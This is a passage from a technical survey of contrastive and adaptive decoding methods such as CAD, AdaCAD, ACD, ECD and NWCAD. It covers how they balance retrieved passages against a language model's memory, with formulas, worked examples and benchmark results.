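A closed-book prediction also depends on how the prompt is worded. Jin and colleagues reduce this dependence by averaging the next-token probabilities from three prompts: a basic one, one that explicitly forbids outside text, and one that asks for a best guess. If the prompts give "1979" probabilities of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3, the average is 0.6. Averaging does not remove an error that all three prompts share. With only one prompt, their method's accuracy on conflicting passages fell from 73.7% to 54.5%. The loss of averaging may not be the only cause, because the method also uses agreement among the three answers.

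*DeCoRe* (Gema, Jin and colleagues, 2024) keeps the prompt identical and alters the model instead. A transformer moves information between words through many small units called attention heads. A few of these, the retrieval heads, do much of the copying from earlier text. To find them, Gema and colleagues hide a fact in a long document, ask the model for it, and score each head by how often it copies the right words. In the second run, they set the output of the highest-scoring heads to zero (ten heads in the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3, for instance), then extrapolate away from the result with the same formula as CAD.

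On NQ-Swap, where the altered answer counts as correct, DeCoRe raised the model's score from 60.6% to 66.1%, while CAD raised it to 74.2%. On Natural Questions with a supporting passage, DeCoRe scored higher than CAD, at 70.7% against 69.8%, and ordinary decoding scored 69.7%. The masked run apparently still uses some of the passage, which makes the contrast weaker.

The masking may also remove more than passage reading. Gema and colleagues suggest that it disturbs the flow of information from the question to the answer, which would explain why their method slightly changes scores on questions without any passage. The masked model is thus a damaged version of the reader and a poor source of reliable answers from memory. The method also requires access to the network's internals, whereas the other baselines need only the logits.

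### Three baselines under one scoring rule

Most published comparisons change the baseline and the scoring rule together. *Accept or Repair* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2026) applied CAD's scoring rule to three baselines, with γ as the strength and therefore a passage weight of 1 + γ. The paper's main proposal is to check answers against the passage before changing them. The experiments used six instruction-tuned models from the Qwen3, Llama 3.1 and Mistral families, with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters. The counterfactual passages came from NQ-Swap and FaithEval, a multiple-choice set whose passages support a false answer. In both sets, the altered answer counted as correct. The ordinary passages came from Natural Questions, SQuAD and HotpotQA, whose questions require combining two paragraphs. Plain sampling scored 60.3 on the counterfactual group and 74.7 on the ordinary one, measured by accuracy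 for FaithEval and word overlap for the other sets. Because the unrelated passage was simply taken from another question and there was no third run, the comparison tests Zhao and colleagues' baseline but not their full method.

| Baseline | γ | Change, counterfactual | Change, ordinary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question alone | 0.5 | +5.9 | −0.1 |
| Question alone (selected) | 1 | +7.8 | −2.1 |
| Unrelated passage | 0.5 | +4.5 | +0.7 |
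| Unrelated passage (selected) | 1 | +5.8 | −0.3 |
| Instruction to ignore | 1 | +4.5 | +0.8 |
| Instruction to ignore (selected) | 2 | +5.8 | 0.0 |

Much of the difference between the baselines in the selected rows, the paper's main results, comes from the strength, γ. In those rows, the question alone follows passages best but damages ordinary answers more than the other two baselines do. At γ = 0.5, it gives almost the same pair of numbers as the other two at their selected settings. Its score on the development questions was 2.67 at γ = 0.5 and 2.66 at γ = 1, but Lee and colleagues kept 1 because their rule favoured a method's originally recommended setting in near ties. The ignore instruction needs a larger γ for a similar effect, which is what a leak from the passage would produce.

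The ranking also changes with the data and the model. The ignore instruction was the best of the three on NQ-Swap and the worst on FaithEval. On separate test sets, both prompts containing a passage beat the question alone, whether the passages were counterfactual or ordinary. But with Yi-1.5-9B, the ignore instruction lowered the overall score from 67.9 to 56.1, while the unrelated passage barely changed it, at 68.2.

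One difference does seem to come from the baselines themselves. The question-only contrast does the most harm when the model's closed-book answer agrees with a correct passage. Lee and colleagues looked at ordinary questions that plain sampling had answered correctly with words from the passage. Contrasting with the question alone made 15.1% of these answers wrong when the closed-book answer was also right, and 11.5% when it was wrong. The figures were 9.0% and 9.9% for the unrelated passage, and 7.1% and 9.1% for the ignore instruction. The question-only contrast can also promote the wrong detail from a correct passage. Asked how many games in a row a basketball team had won, Qwen3-8B correctly answered 111, but with the question-only contrast it answered "two", the number of long winning streaks mentioned in the same passage.

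All these settings amplify the passage's influence, so the +7.8 would be a loss for a system that should resist false passages. The comparison doesn't test any weight below 1, so its scores can't justify using the question alone as the baseline for interpolation. The argument for that choice is based on what the system falls back on when the passage gets less weight.

### When the templates differ

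Kim and colleagues tested ACD only on base models, which are not trained to follow instructions. They warn that an instruction-tuned model may begin with "According to the given context ..." when it has a passage and go straight to the answer when it doesn't. The first words of the two runs then differ even if both runs give the same answer.

Suppose both runs would eventually answer 1979, with these invented probabilities for the first token:

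| First token | Question alone | With the passage | Result at w = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| "According" | 0.01 | 0.90 | above 0.99 |
| "1979" | 0.90 | 0.09 | below 0.01 |
| "1978" | 0.09 | 0.01 | below 0.01 |

The large difference that the rule amplified is one of phrasing. The longer answer may also fail exact match. A few tokens later, the run without the passage has to continue a sentence about a context it was never given, and its prediction for the year may no longer resemble what it would have predicted from memory. A weight below 1 does not remove the problem, because the prediction with the passage for "1978" and "1979" at this first position reflects only the unusual case in which the model skips its introduction.

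The remedy is to request the same form of answer in both prompts. Lee and colleagues put the sentence "Reply with only the answer, a few words at most" in every free-form prompt. Kim and colleagues give the model five worked examples in both runs and end both prompts with "Answer:". Using an unrelated passage in the no-retrieval prompt also largely avoids the mismatch, because the introduction then becomes likely in both runs. It is worth printing the most probable first tokens of each run for a few dozen questions before tuning anything else. The contrast is measuring style if those tokens differ mainly in words such as "According", "Based" or "The".

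### When both runs continue a false answer

Even with a perfect baseline prompt, the no-retrieval run stops being a clean test of the model's memory once the answer has begun. In an example from Kim and colleagues, Llama 2 7B is asked who voices Nala in *The Lion King*. It correctly answers Moira Kelly from the question alone, but answers Whoopi Goldberg when given an unhelpful passage. Suppose that "Whoopi" is a single token and that the decoder has just chosen it. Both runs must now continue from "Whoopi", and both give "Goldberg" a probability of, say, 0.99. The combining formula gives 0.99^(1−w) × 0.99^w, which is 0.99 for every value of w, so changing the weight at this point can't recover the right name.

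The decision therefore has to come before the false answer starts. In this example, ACD gave the passage a weight of only 0.35 at the first token and produced "Moira Kelly". Kim and colleagues measured how well ACD's weight separates questions the model knew but received an unhelpful passage for from questions it did not know but received a helpful passage for. They used AUROC, the chance that a random question from the helpful group gets a higher weight than one from the unhelpful group, so guessing would score 50%. For Llama 2 7B on TriviaQA, the weight at the first token scored 80.5%, against 72.3% for the average over the whole answer. The first-token weight separated the groups best in eleven of twelve combinations of model and dataset. These two groups are the easiest to tell apart, so the scores would be lower on a full mix of questions.

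The token that matters is the first one at which the competing answers differ. "John Adams" and "John Quincy Adams" first differ at the second word. An introduction such as "According to the passage" delays that token further, which is another reason to ask for only the answer.

### The cost of the second run

With the question alone as the baseline, the second run repeats the question and the answer but not the passage. Xu estimates the computation by counting the tokens that the model processes, each of which costs roughly two arithmetic operations per parameter:

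ordinary decoding: passage + question + answer

with the second run: passage + 2 × question + 2 × answer

For a 200-token passage, a question and instruction totaling 40 tokens, and a 5-token answer, ordinary decoding processes 245 tokens and contrastive decoding with the question alone processes 290, or 1.18 times as many. Lee and colleagues measured the same ratio for the question alone across their tests. The ratio was 2.00 for an unrelated passage and 2.01 for the ignore instruction, because the second prompt is then about as long as the first. Masking heads also requires processing the full prompt twice. Averaging three closed-book wordings would raise the total in the example to 380 tokens, about 1.55 times the ordinary count.

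The saving shrinks as answers get longer. With an answer of 300 tokens, the question-only ratio in the example rises to 1.63. Token counts also understate the delay, because each new token needs a forward pass for every prompt, even a short one. On short answers from Qwen3-8B, Lee and colleagues found that CAD took 1.32 times as long as plain sampling, although it processed few extra tokens. Zhao and colleagues, whose method uses three runs, report that decoding is about three times slower than usual and suggest spreading the runs over several graphics cards.

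The order of the prompt can save some computation. A model's internal representation of a passage depends only on the text before it, so a system can store the representation and reuse it whenever that text is identical. If the instruction to ignore the passage comes after it, both runs can use the same stored representation. A fixed unrelated paragraph at the start of the prompt needs processing only once for all questions, whereas the most distant passage changes with every question and must be processed each time.

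## Setting the strength of the contrast

Once both prompts are fixed, the only remaining choice is the passage weight. It can be one number for every question, or the decoder can recompute it for each token from the two predictions. The first experiments used a fixed number. Most later methods compute the weight, and they differ in which property of the predictions they use to decide how much influence the passage should have.

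### One strength for every question

Shi and colleagues ran CAD at a strength of 1 on conflicting passages and 0.5 on summaries. LLaMA-30B's exact match score rose from 9.6 to 37.7 on NQ-Swap, where the altered answer counts as correct. It rose from 25.8 to 50.6 on a set of proverbs that the model must finish in an unusual way, such as ending "Better late than" with "early". Even with ordinary passages from Natural Questions, it rose from 23.8 to 34.0. Among OPT models of 125 million to 30 billion parameters, the gain on both conflict sets grew with size, which Shi and colleagues took as a sign that larger models rely more on memory.

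These results reflect the models available at the time. Without contrast, LLaMA-30B gave the altered answer less than one time in ten, so CAD had a lot of room to help. The 11-billion-parameter version of FLAN-T5, an instruction-tuned model in the same experiment, already scored 73.0 on NQ-Swap. CAD raised that score by four points but lowered the model's score by three on the original Natural Questions, which was part of its training data. The four base models in *AdaCAD*, all newer than LLaMA-30B, scored between 47.8 and 56.9 on NQ-Swap without contrast.

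A fixed high contrast strength can lower accuracy when the passages come from a real retriever. Kim and colleagues gave Llama 2 7B the top retrieved passage for each TriviaQA question. On questions with unhelpful passages, CAD lowered exact match from 33.50 to 24.75, as one would expect when it amplifies the wrong text. But it also lowered exact match from 87.40 to 73.69 on questions with helpful passages, where amplification should work best.

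Jiang and colleagues tried a range of fixed weights. They first asked each model about a fact in three different wordings, without a passage, to see whether it knew the answer. They then paired the question with either a true passage or one that named a different answer of the same type. The scores below are for the base version of Llama 3 8B. Each column covers 400 questions, and only the true answer counts as correct.

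| Passage weight | Correction cases | Resistance cases | Agreement cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.00 | 91.50 | 91.00 |
| 0.25 | 10.50 | 71.00 | 92.50 |
| 0.5 | 40.75 | 42.50 | 89.25 |
| 0.75 | 70.50 | 17.75 | 81.75 |
| 1 | 59.50 | 4.50 | 64.75 |
| 1.25 | 44.50 | 1.50 | 41.50 |
| 1.5 | 33.00 | 1.00 | 30.50 |
| 2 | 21.75 | 0.75 | 21.25 |

Between 0 and 0.75, every gain in the correction column comes with a loss in the resistance column, and the even blend is mediocre at both. Above 1, results get worse in all three columns. The other three base models tested did best on correction cases at 1, so amplification did not help any of the four, even where the passage was right and the model's memory was wrong.

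Even with its strength tuned, CAD scores below ordinary decoding. For each of five question sets, *AdaCAD* chose CAD's strength using 500 questions from the training data. The chosen strength was 0.25 for three sets and 0.5 for the other two. With these settings, Llama 3 8B averaged 59.2 across the five sets. Ordinary decoding averaged 62.9 and scored higher on every set.

### How amplification spoils correct answers

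In the agreement cases, each run gives the right answer on its own, yet the score drops from 64.75 at a weight of 1 to 21.25 at a weight of 2. Much of the damage is to the answer's form. The combining formula applies to every token, including the one that ends the answer, so a weight above 1 also exaggerates the passage's effect on where the answer stops.

A high weight can make the model continue past a correct short answer. Suppose it has just written "Sudan", and the question alone gives stopping a probability of 90%. Adding a passage in full prose lowers that to 55%, so ordinary decoding still stops. At a weight of 2, stopping gets 0.55² / 0.90 = 0.34 and continuing gets 0.45² / 0.10 = 2.03, so the model continues with a probability of 0.86. These figures are invented, but Llama 3 8B behaved this way when Jiang and colleagues asked it which country has the most pyramids. At a weight of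 0.75 it answered "Sudan", and at 2 it copied the passage's sentence about Sudan and its 200 to 255 known pyramids. The longer answer is true but fails exact match.

Qwen2.5-7B made the opposite error and ended its answers too early. It shortened "Greenland shark" to "Greenland" and "Alexander Fleming" to "Alexander", and its score on agreement cases fell from 87% at a weight of 0.75 to 36% at 2. Jiang and colleagues suggest that Qwen's memory prediction strongly favours stopping and that extrapolation amplifies this. But in their formula, a weight above 1 divides by the memory prediction, so a memory preference for stopping would make stopping less likely. The passage must have made stopping more likely than it was without the passage.

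Mistral 7B sometimes produced only junk, such as rows of underscores, a copyright notice from a scraped web page, or the bare word "Instructions:". This happens because CAD divides by very small probabilities. If a junk token has a probability of one in a million without the passage and one in a thousand with it, its score at a weight of 2 is 0.001² / 0.000001 = 1. A correct token with a probability of 0.9 in both cases scores only 0.9. The plausibility filter from *Contrastive Decoding* would remove such junk, but the published version of CAD doesn't include one. A filter also wouldn't help with length, because stopping and continuing are usually both plausible enough to pass.

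Giving partial credit makes the drop only a little smaller. Llama 3 8B's score for word overlap with the accepted answer still falls from 73.9 to 37.9 on agreement cases, although this score also penalises long answers.

### Weights that follow disagreement

AdaCAD was an attempt to keep CAD's benefit on conflicting passages without paying for it elsewhere. It replaces the fixed strength with the Jensen–Shannon divergence of the two predictions, recomputed at every token. The decoder averages the predictions and measures how far each lies from the average:

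mix(y) = ½ × memory(y) + ½ × passage(y)

JSD = ½ × KL(memory, mix) + ½ × KL(passage, mix)

w = 1 + JSD

With logarithms to base 2, the divergence runs from 0 for identical predictions to 1 for predictions that share no token. With natural logarithms the maximum would be 0.69, so the choice of base matters in an implementation. For long outputs such as summaries, *AdaCAD* sets a minimum of 0.3, because the divergence tends to be low over the first few tokens, where the model writes generic openings.

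In the running example with two dates, the probabilities of "1979", "1978" and a third token are 0.70, 0.10 and 0.20 from memory, and 0.25, 0.65 and 0.10 with the passage. Averaging the two predictions gives a mix of 0.475, 0.375 and 0.15. The predictions' distances from this mix are 0.284 and 0.226, and half their sum, the divergence, is 0.255. The passage weight is therefore about 1.25, which raises the false answer, "1978", from 0.65 to 0.79. AdaCAD relies on the passage being right whenever the two predictions disagree, because the divergence only controls how far the decoder shifts toward the passage.

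AdaCAD follows passages better than CAD overall. *AdaCAD* compared NQ-Swap with a matching set without conflicts, in which the passages state whatever Llama 3 70B itself would have answered. CAD raised the model's score from 51.6 to 79.6 on the conflicting passages but lowered it from 88.2 to 64.0 on the others. AdaCAD scored 62.8 and 86.4. One Natural Questions example asks how many steps Toronto's CN Tower has. Ordinary decoding gave 1,776, which counts only the steps to the main deck. CAD produced a sentence about a man who had climbed the stairs in 1989 instead of an answer, and AdaCAD gave the accepted answer, 2,579.

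However, the divergence is an imprecise measure of conflict. Its highest value within an answer averaged 0.45 on the conflicting passages and 0.28 on those that agreed with the model, so a fair part of it comes from something other than disagreement about the answer, presumably wording. The gains are also concentrated in one question set. Averaged over four base models, AdaCAD scores 13.1 points above ordinary decoding on NQ-Swap, where the altered answer counts as correct, but only 0.2 points above it on the other five sets. With instruction-tuned models, the advantage mostly shrinks. Llama 3 8B Instruct averages 57.41 with AdaCAD and 57.37 without, and the instruction-tuned Mistral 7B does slightly worse with it.

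Yuan, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Discerning and Resolving Knowledge Conflicts through Adaptive Decoding with Contextual Information-Entropy Constraint*, give different tokens different weights within the same step. Their method, COIECD, starts from the hypothesis that the entropy of natural text stays within a narrow band. Entropy measures how uncertain a prediction is. It is zero when one token has all the probability and highest when all tokens are equally likely:

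H = −sum over all tokens of P(y) × log P(y)

If a passage fits what the model already knows, the reasoning goes, each token's surprise with the passage in the prompt should stay close to the entropy of the memory prediction. The method measures the gap for every token and treats tokens with unusual gaps as signs of conflict:

gap(y) = −log passage(y) − H(memory)

inside the bounds: score(y) = log memory(y) + a × [log passage(y) − log memory(y)]

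outside the bounds: score(y) = log passage(y) + a × [log passage(y) − log memory(y)]

The passage weight is *a* for tokens inside the bounds and 1 + *a* for tokens outside. These formulas need log-probabilities rather than raw logits, because the softmax normalizing constants no longer cancel when tokens have different weights.

Yuan and colleagues set a to 1, which cancels the memory terms for tokens inside the bounds. These tokens therefore get just their passage prediction, although the paper describes them as leaning on memory. The weight on the passage prediction is then 1 inside the bounds and 2 outside, so COIECD never reduces a passage's influence below its ordinary level. The test for conflict, as printed, also depends on the passage prediction alone. To set the bounds, the method first puts the gaps through a softmax, which removes H(memory) because it is the same for every token.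 With the published settings, tokens with more than a quarter of the leading token's probability fall outside the bounds when there are at least two of them, counting the leading token. Tokens less than four times as likely as the least likely one also fall outside. In the example, "1978" at 0.65 and "1979" at 0.25 meet the first condition, so both get a weight of 2 and the false answer scores much higher.

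COIECD does moderately well in its own paper. It raised Llama 2 13B's SQuAD score from 54.46 to 57.10, and with a 3-billion-parameter FLAN-T5 on Natural Questions it gained almost three points, while CAD lost seven. It did worse than ordinary decoding on the two sets that *AdaCAD* built or adapted for Llama 3 70B, scoring slightly lower on conflicting passages and 4.6 points lower on agreeing ones.

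### Several signals in one gate

*CoCoA* combines three measurements. The first, the Rényi divergence, is another measure of distance between two distributions, and at the setting used it comes to:

D = −2 × log[sum over all tokens of √(memory(y) × passage(y))]

The second is the entropy gap G, the entropy of the memory prediction minus that of the passage prediction, which is positive when the passage makes the model more certain. The third is the margin m between the top two probabilities in the passage prediction. A sigmoid function, which squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, turns the first two into a conflict score s. A second sigmoid produces the passage weight:

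s = sigmoid(D + G)

w = sigmoid(5 × log m + log[(1−s) / s])

(The paper also adds a negligible constant inside the first bracket.) According to the text, high conflict and a confident passage prediction push the weight towards 1. The printed formula does this for confidence and the reverse for conflict, because the last logarithm falls as s rises. Substituting the first line into the second makes it plain:

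w = sigmoid(5 × log m − D − G)

The weight falls when the divergence grows or the passage makes the model more certain. Since log m is never positive and D is never negative, the weight can exceed 0.5 only if the passage makes the model less certain. In the example with two dates, m is 0.40, D is 0.41 and G is −0.06. The weight is then 0.007, so the passage would have almost no effect on a decoder built from the printed formula.

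The public code, with its total weight of 1.5, doesn't show which sign the designers intended, because it fixes the gate at 0.5 instead of computing it, as Jiang and colleagues point out. The published scores fit the code better than the paper. One variant of *CoCoA* also fixes the gate at 0.5, which under the paper's formula blends the two predictions evenly. With this variant, Llama 3 8B gives the altered answer on NQ-Swap 62.5% of the time, compared with 47.8% under ordinary decoding. Blending in more of the model's memory should make altered answers rarer, but a total weight of 1.5 would explain why they became more common. Anyone who wants to use CoCoA has to choose one of these rules, and whether the reported scores apply to that rule would need separate testing.

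### Weights that follow confidence

Other rules compare how sure the model is with and without the passage. Zhao and colleagues take the highest probability in each prediction as its confidence. Write C for the confidence from memory and R for the confidence with the passage:

if C is greater than R: α = 1 − C

otherwise: α = R

The adjustment is therefore small when the model is more confident without the passage and large when it is more confident with it. Zhao and colleagues considered C − R for the first line but rejected it because they want the passage to have a substantial effect even when both confidences are low. The rule is part of their three-run method, in which α is the passage weight as long as the unrelated passage has no effect of its own. In the example, C is 0.70 and R is 0.65, so α is 0.30 and the true answer scores highest.

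The weight changes abruptly when C crosses R. If R is 0.90, the weight is 0.09 when C is 0.91 but 0.90 when C is 0.89, so a negligible difference in confidence shifts the decision from memory to the passage. Compared with a fixed α of 1, the confidence rule raised Llama 2 70B's score from 78.4 to 81.7 on TriviaQA and from 42.6 to 44.3 on PopQA, but lowered it from 58.9 to 55.2 on Natural Questions. The model can answer most TriviaQA questions from memory but only 38% of the Natural Questions, for which the test supplied the supporting passage, so a rule that often favors memory would be expected to do worse there.

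ACD, the adaptive contrastive decoding of Kim and colleagues, uses the entropy of the whole prediction instead of its top probability, and has no jump:

w = H(memory) / [H(memory) + H(passage)]

The weight is 0.5 when the two predictions are equally uncertain. It rises towards 1 when the passage makes the model more certain and falls towards 0 when the passage makes it less certain. This assumes that a useful passage will reduce the entropy, while an irrelevant or confusing one will leave it unchanged or increase it. The difference should be clearest when the model can already answer from memory, because its entropy without the passage is then low.

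For the two dates, the entropy is 0.80 from memory and 0.86 with the passage, using natural logarithms. The weight is therefore 0.80 / (0.80 + 0.86), or about 0.48, which is below the reversal point of 0.67. ACD recovers the true answer, with "1979" at 0.52 and "1978" at 0.30. A fixed weight of 0.5 would also have recovered it, so adapting the weight made little difference here.

The rule fails when the false passage is more forceful, because a clearly stated wrong date lowers the entropy just as a clearly stated correct one does. Suppose the passage prediction were 0.94 for "1978", 0.04 for "1979" and 0.02 for the third token. Its entropy would drop to 0.27, the weight would rise to 0.75, and the reversal point would fall to 0.38. The false answer would then be the most likely, with a probability of 0.82.

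Another problem arises when both predictions are nearly certain, because the weight then depends on a tiny difference in entropy. For example, entropies of 0.01 and 0.03 give a weight of 0.25. This matters only if the predictions favour different tokens.

### Conflict without direction

The table applies the rules to the same two dates, where 1979 is the true answer.

| Rule | Passage weight | Probability of "1979" |
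|---|---|---|
| Ordinary decoding | 1 | 0.25 |
| CAD at strength 1 | 2 | 0.02 |
| AdaCAD | 1.25 | 0.15 |
| COIECD | 2 for both years | 0.02 |
| CoCoA, public code | 1.5 | 0.08 |
| CoCoA, printed formula | 0.007 | 0.70 |
| Confidence rule | 0.30 | 0.60 |
| ACD | 0.48 | 0.52 |

This example is not a ranking of the rules, because every rule that looks good here would have failed with the same probabilities if the true answer had been 1978.

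The table shows why divergence is a poor guide to the weight. Jensen–Shannon divergence is symmetric: swapping the memory and passage predictions leaves it at 0.255. It can therefore show that the two runs conflict but not which one to trust, and the direction in AdaCAD comes entirely from the designers' decision to add the divergence to 1. The Rényi divergence in CoCoA has the same limitation, since it is symmetric at the published setting. In the resistance cases of Jiang and colleagues, ordinary decoding with Llama 3 8B scored only 4.50, and all three adaptive rules scored lower: AdaCAD 3.25, COIECD 1.75 and CoCoA's public code 1.00.

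Comparing entropies or top probabilities can at least indicate which prediction to favour, because the result changes when the predictions swap places. Jiang and colleagues tested how well four simple signals distinguish correction cases from resistance cases. Checking whether the two runs favour different tokens was barely better than guessing, because they do so in both kinds of case. Comparing the two entropies or the two top probabilities was clearly more accurate than using a threshold on the divergence. These comparisons identify the more confident prediction, which is right more often than chance but far from always.

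### ACD with a real retriever

Kim and colleagues tested whether entropy is good enough in practice. They compared ACD with Zhao and colleagues' method on the same questions, retrieved passages and four models (Llama 2 in two sizes, Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B). These are the exact-match scores for Llama 2 7B.

| Decoding | TriviaQA, helpful | TriviaQA, unhelpful | Natural Questions, helpful | Natural Questions, unhelpful | PopQA, helpful | PopQA, unhelpful |
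|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 87.40 | 33.50 | 61.31 | 12.40 | 81.21 | 7.77 |
| CAD | 73.69 | 24.75 | 51.61 | 9.05 | 72.18 | 6.03 |
| Confidence rule | 86.03 | 40.79 | 52.18 | 16.52 | 77.39 | 11.42 |
| ACD | 88.01 | 42.06 | 56.60 | 17.88 | 82.77 | 11.46 |

Across all questions, ACD beat ordinary decoding in all twelve combinations of model and dataset, by 1.5 to 7.4 points. It gained most on TriviaQA, where the models' parametric knowledge is strongest. With Llama 2 7B, it also outscored every fixed weight between 0 and 1 that Kim and colleagues tried.

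When the passage was helpful, ACD scored lower than ordinary decoding on Natural Questions with all four models, by 4.7 points for the model in the table and by 1.1 to 2.5 points for the others. On TriviaQA and PopQA, it scored slightly higher even with helpful passages. A model that remembers little about a subject may still produce a fairly confident wrong answer, and ACD then gives that answer too much weight.

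Kim and colleagues tested how well the first-token weight distinguishes helpful passages from unhelpful ones under both ACD and the confidence rule. With Llama 2 7B, ACD's weight scored 73.3% on Natural Questions, 80.1% on PopQA and 80.5% on TriviaQA. The confidence rule scored 53.9%, 68.8% and 63.0% respectively, where guessing gives 50%. Entropy therefore helps distinguish the passages, but it still puts a helpful and an unhelpful passage in the wrong order about one time in four or five.

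Most of the gain comes from passages that lack the answer rather than passages that state a false one. On NQ-Swap, with the altered answer counted as correct, ACD scored about the same as ordinary decoding. Kim and colleagues present this as a strength because it shows that ACD does not discard a relevant passage merely for contradicting the model. But it also means that ACD gives almost no protection against a passage that clearly states a false answer. Jiang and colleagues did not include ACD in their comparison, so its score on their resistance cases is unknown.

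### Absolute and relative confidence

*ECD* (Sui, Xu and colleagues, AAAI 2026) raises a different objection to entropy and top probability. Both are computed after the softmax, which keeps only the differences between logits. Logits of 10, 8 and 5 therefore give the same probabilities as logits of 82, 80 and 77 (0.876, 0.119 and 0.006). Sui and colleagues regard a large logit as a sign that similar material was common in the training data, so in their view the second set rests on far more evidence, and the softmax discards this information.

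They describe two errors that an entropy rule can make. When asked for the main programming languages, a model may spread its probability over Java, C++ and Python, which are all acceptable answers. The rule would treat the flat distribution as a sign of ignorance and lower that source's weight. When asked for the current president of the United States, a model with outdated knowledge may put nearly all its probability on a former president, and the rule would treat the sharp distribution as a sign of knowledge.

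Their remedy, evidence-guided contrastive decoding (ECD), keeps ACD's ratio and replaces the entropies. It takes the K largest logits, with K set to 25, and changes any negative ones to zero. It treats the results, e₁ to e_K, as the parameters of a Dirichlet distribution, which is a distribution over possible lists of probabilities and becomes narrower as its parameters grow. With E as their total and ψ as the digamma function (the derivative of the logarithm of the gamma function), the method computes:

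relative uncertainty = −sum over k of (e_k / E) × [ψ(e_k + 1) − ψ(E + 1)]

absolute uncertainty = K / sum over k of (e_k + 1)

U = relative uncertainty × absolute uncertainty

w = U(memory) / [U(memory) + U(passage)]

Suppose the logits are 10, 8 and 5 from memory and 82, 80 and 77 with the passage, with K set to 3 to keep the arithmetic short. The absolute uncertainties are then 3/26 and 3/242, or 0.115 and 0.012, and the relative uncertainties are 1.02 and 1.09. The resulting weight is 0.90, whereas ACD would give 0.50.

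The relative part of this calculation uses each logit's share of the total, so it can treat a prediction that strongly favors one token as almost uniform. For logits of 82, 80 and 77, the shares are 0.34, 0.33 and 0.32, even though the first token has a probability of 0.876. A more basic difficulty is that ordinary training on next-token prediction scores only the probabilities and does not directly fix the overall level of the logits, so only experiments can show whether that level reflects evidence.

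With three chat models from the Llama family and four question sets, ECD averaged 1.5 to 2.5 points more than ACD and 4.4 to 4.8 more than ordinary decoding. ACD also beat ordinary decoding by two to three points on these chat models, whereas Kim and colleagues had tested it only on base models. Sui and colleagues also ran Llama 3 8B Instruct with the supporting passages that the datasets provide, and again with the search result ranked tenth, to simulate poor retrieval.

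| Decoding | TriviaQA, supporting | TriviaQA, tenth-ranked | Natural Questions, supporting | Natural Questions, tenth-ranked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question alone | 61.56 | 61.56 | 36.54 | 36.54 |
| Ordinary, with passage | 84.25 | 37.55 | 62.52 | 22.42 |
| CAD | 73.27 | 25.73 | 57.83 | 24.53 |
| ACD | 84.38 | 56.38 | 62.04 | 42.91 |
| ECD | 85.36 | 62.30 | 62.20 | 45.20 |

A poor passage lowered ordinary decoding's score on TriviaQA by 24 points compared with no passage. ACD recovered most of that loss and ECD recovered all of it. With the supporting passages in the table, neither method scored more than half a point below ordinary decoding. On Natural Questions, both methods scored higher with the tenth-ranked passage than the model did with no passage, so some of these supposedly irrelevant passages must have been useful.

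A trial of fixed weights gives the clearest argument for adapting the weight in some way. With the same model and the top search result, the best fixed weight was 0.4 for TriviaQA, 0.6 for PopQA and HotpotQA, and 1 for Natural Questions. ECD beat the best fixed weight on all four datasets, by 5.3 points on TriviaQA and 0.9 on PopQA. It is less clear that absolute confidence explains ECD's lead over ACD, because Sui and colleagues varied K and the fixed weight but did not test the two kinds of uncertainty separately.

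The change also doesn't help against false passages. On NQ-Swap, again scored by the altered answer, ECD followed the passage about as often as ordinary decoding did, and more often than ACD did. A false passage can produce both large logits and a sharp distribution just by putting the wrong name where the model expects an answer.

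## Switching between memory and passage instead of blending them

A blended score almost always keeps some of the passage's influence, because the computed weight is rarely exactly 0. A switching rule can set that weight to exactly 0 and choose the next token as if there were no passage, as Tao and Agrawal's No-Worse Context-Aware Decoding (NWCAD) does. Adaptive Regime Routing (ARR), from Jiang and colleagues, still blends the predictions made with and without the passage, but at each token it switches between reducing the passage's influence and amplifying it.

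### How a small weight can change a correct answer

A low passage weight preserves memory's answer only if it is below the reversal point, m / (m + p). Here m is the log-odds of memory's token over the passage's token in the memory prediction, and p is the log-odds of the passage's token over memory's token in the passage prediction. The reversal point can be very low. Suppose the memory prediction gives the right token a probability of 0.50 and a wrong one 0.45, while the passage prediction gives them 0.10 and 0.85. Then m is 0.11 and p is 2.14, so the reversal point is about 0.05, and a decoder with a passage weight of only 0.1 picks the wrong token.

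Blending can introduce an error at any token of a multi-token answer, and a weight above 1 can change an answer even when both runs agree on it. One of Tao and Agrawal's questions is who played Dumbledore after the first actor died. The model answered correctly without the passage, giving Michael Gambon, and the passage confirmed it. Ordinary decoding with the passage kept that answer, but CAD, AdaCAD and CoCoA all changed it to Richard Harris, the first actor.

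At a weight of 0, the decoder copies the memory logits, so greedy decoding picks the same token as it would without the passage, and the next step starts from the same text. If the decoder copies memory at every step, the whole answer is identical to the closed-book answer, including any mistakes. No fixed positive weight can guarantee this. The match is no longer guaranteed from the first token for which the decoder uses anything other than memory.

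### The three steps of No-Worse Context-Aware Decoding

NWCAD runs the model with and without the passage and measures two things: the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the predictions, and the margin of each prediction, which is the gap between its two highest probabilities. For each token it then goes through these steps:

1. If the divergence is at most 0.3 and the memory prediction has a margin of at least 0.30, copy the memory logits.
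2. Otherwise, if the passage prediction has a margin of at least 0.05, copy the passage logits.
3. Otherwise, use a contrastive rule. The default is CoCoA, but CAD or AdaCAD can take its place.

The passage weight is therefore 0 in step 1 and 1 in step 2. In step 3 it is above 1, so the rule amplifies the passage when the passage prediction is nearly tied between two tokens.

Step 1 needs the margin as well as the divergence because two predictions can be close to each other and both uncertain, in which case there is no firm answer from memory to protect. The margin requirement can also leave a correct answer unprotected. In the example with probabilities of 0.50 and 0.45, memory's margin is only 0.05, so NWCAD goes to step 2 and follows the passage to the wrong token, whereas an exact fallback to memory would have kept the correct one.

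The example with two dates passes both tests. Memory gives "1979" a probability of 0.70 and the next most likely answer 0.20, a margin of 0.50. The divergence is 0.255 with base-2 logarithms and 0.18 with natural ones, both below 0.3. NWCAD therefore copies memory and answers 1979. It did the same when Tao and Agrawal actually tested the question about China, while ordinary decoding, CAD, AdaCAD and CoCoA all answered 1978.

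To save computation, Tao and Agrawal calculate the divergence over only the 50 most probable tokens of each prediction. This shortcut never changed the decision in step 1 on the 784 generated tokens they checked. The switch still requires the second run, because the rule needs both predictions before it can choose. NWCAD takes about as much time per token as the contrastive rule inside it, and up to 12% less time on short answers.

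### Tests on restated, distracting and helpful passages

Tao and Agrawal attached new passages to questions from an open-domain version of Natural Questions and divided them into three slices:

- In the **restated** slice, the passage repeats a correct answer that the model already gives without it.
- In the **distractor** slice, the model also knows the answer, but the passage offers something similar and wrong, such as a nearby year.
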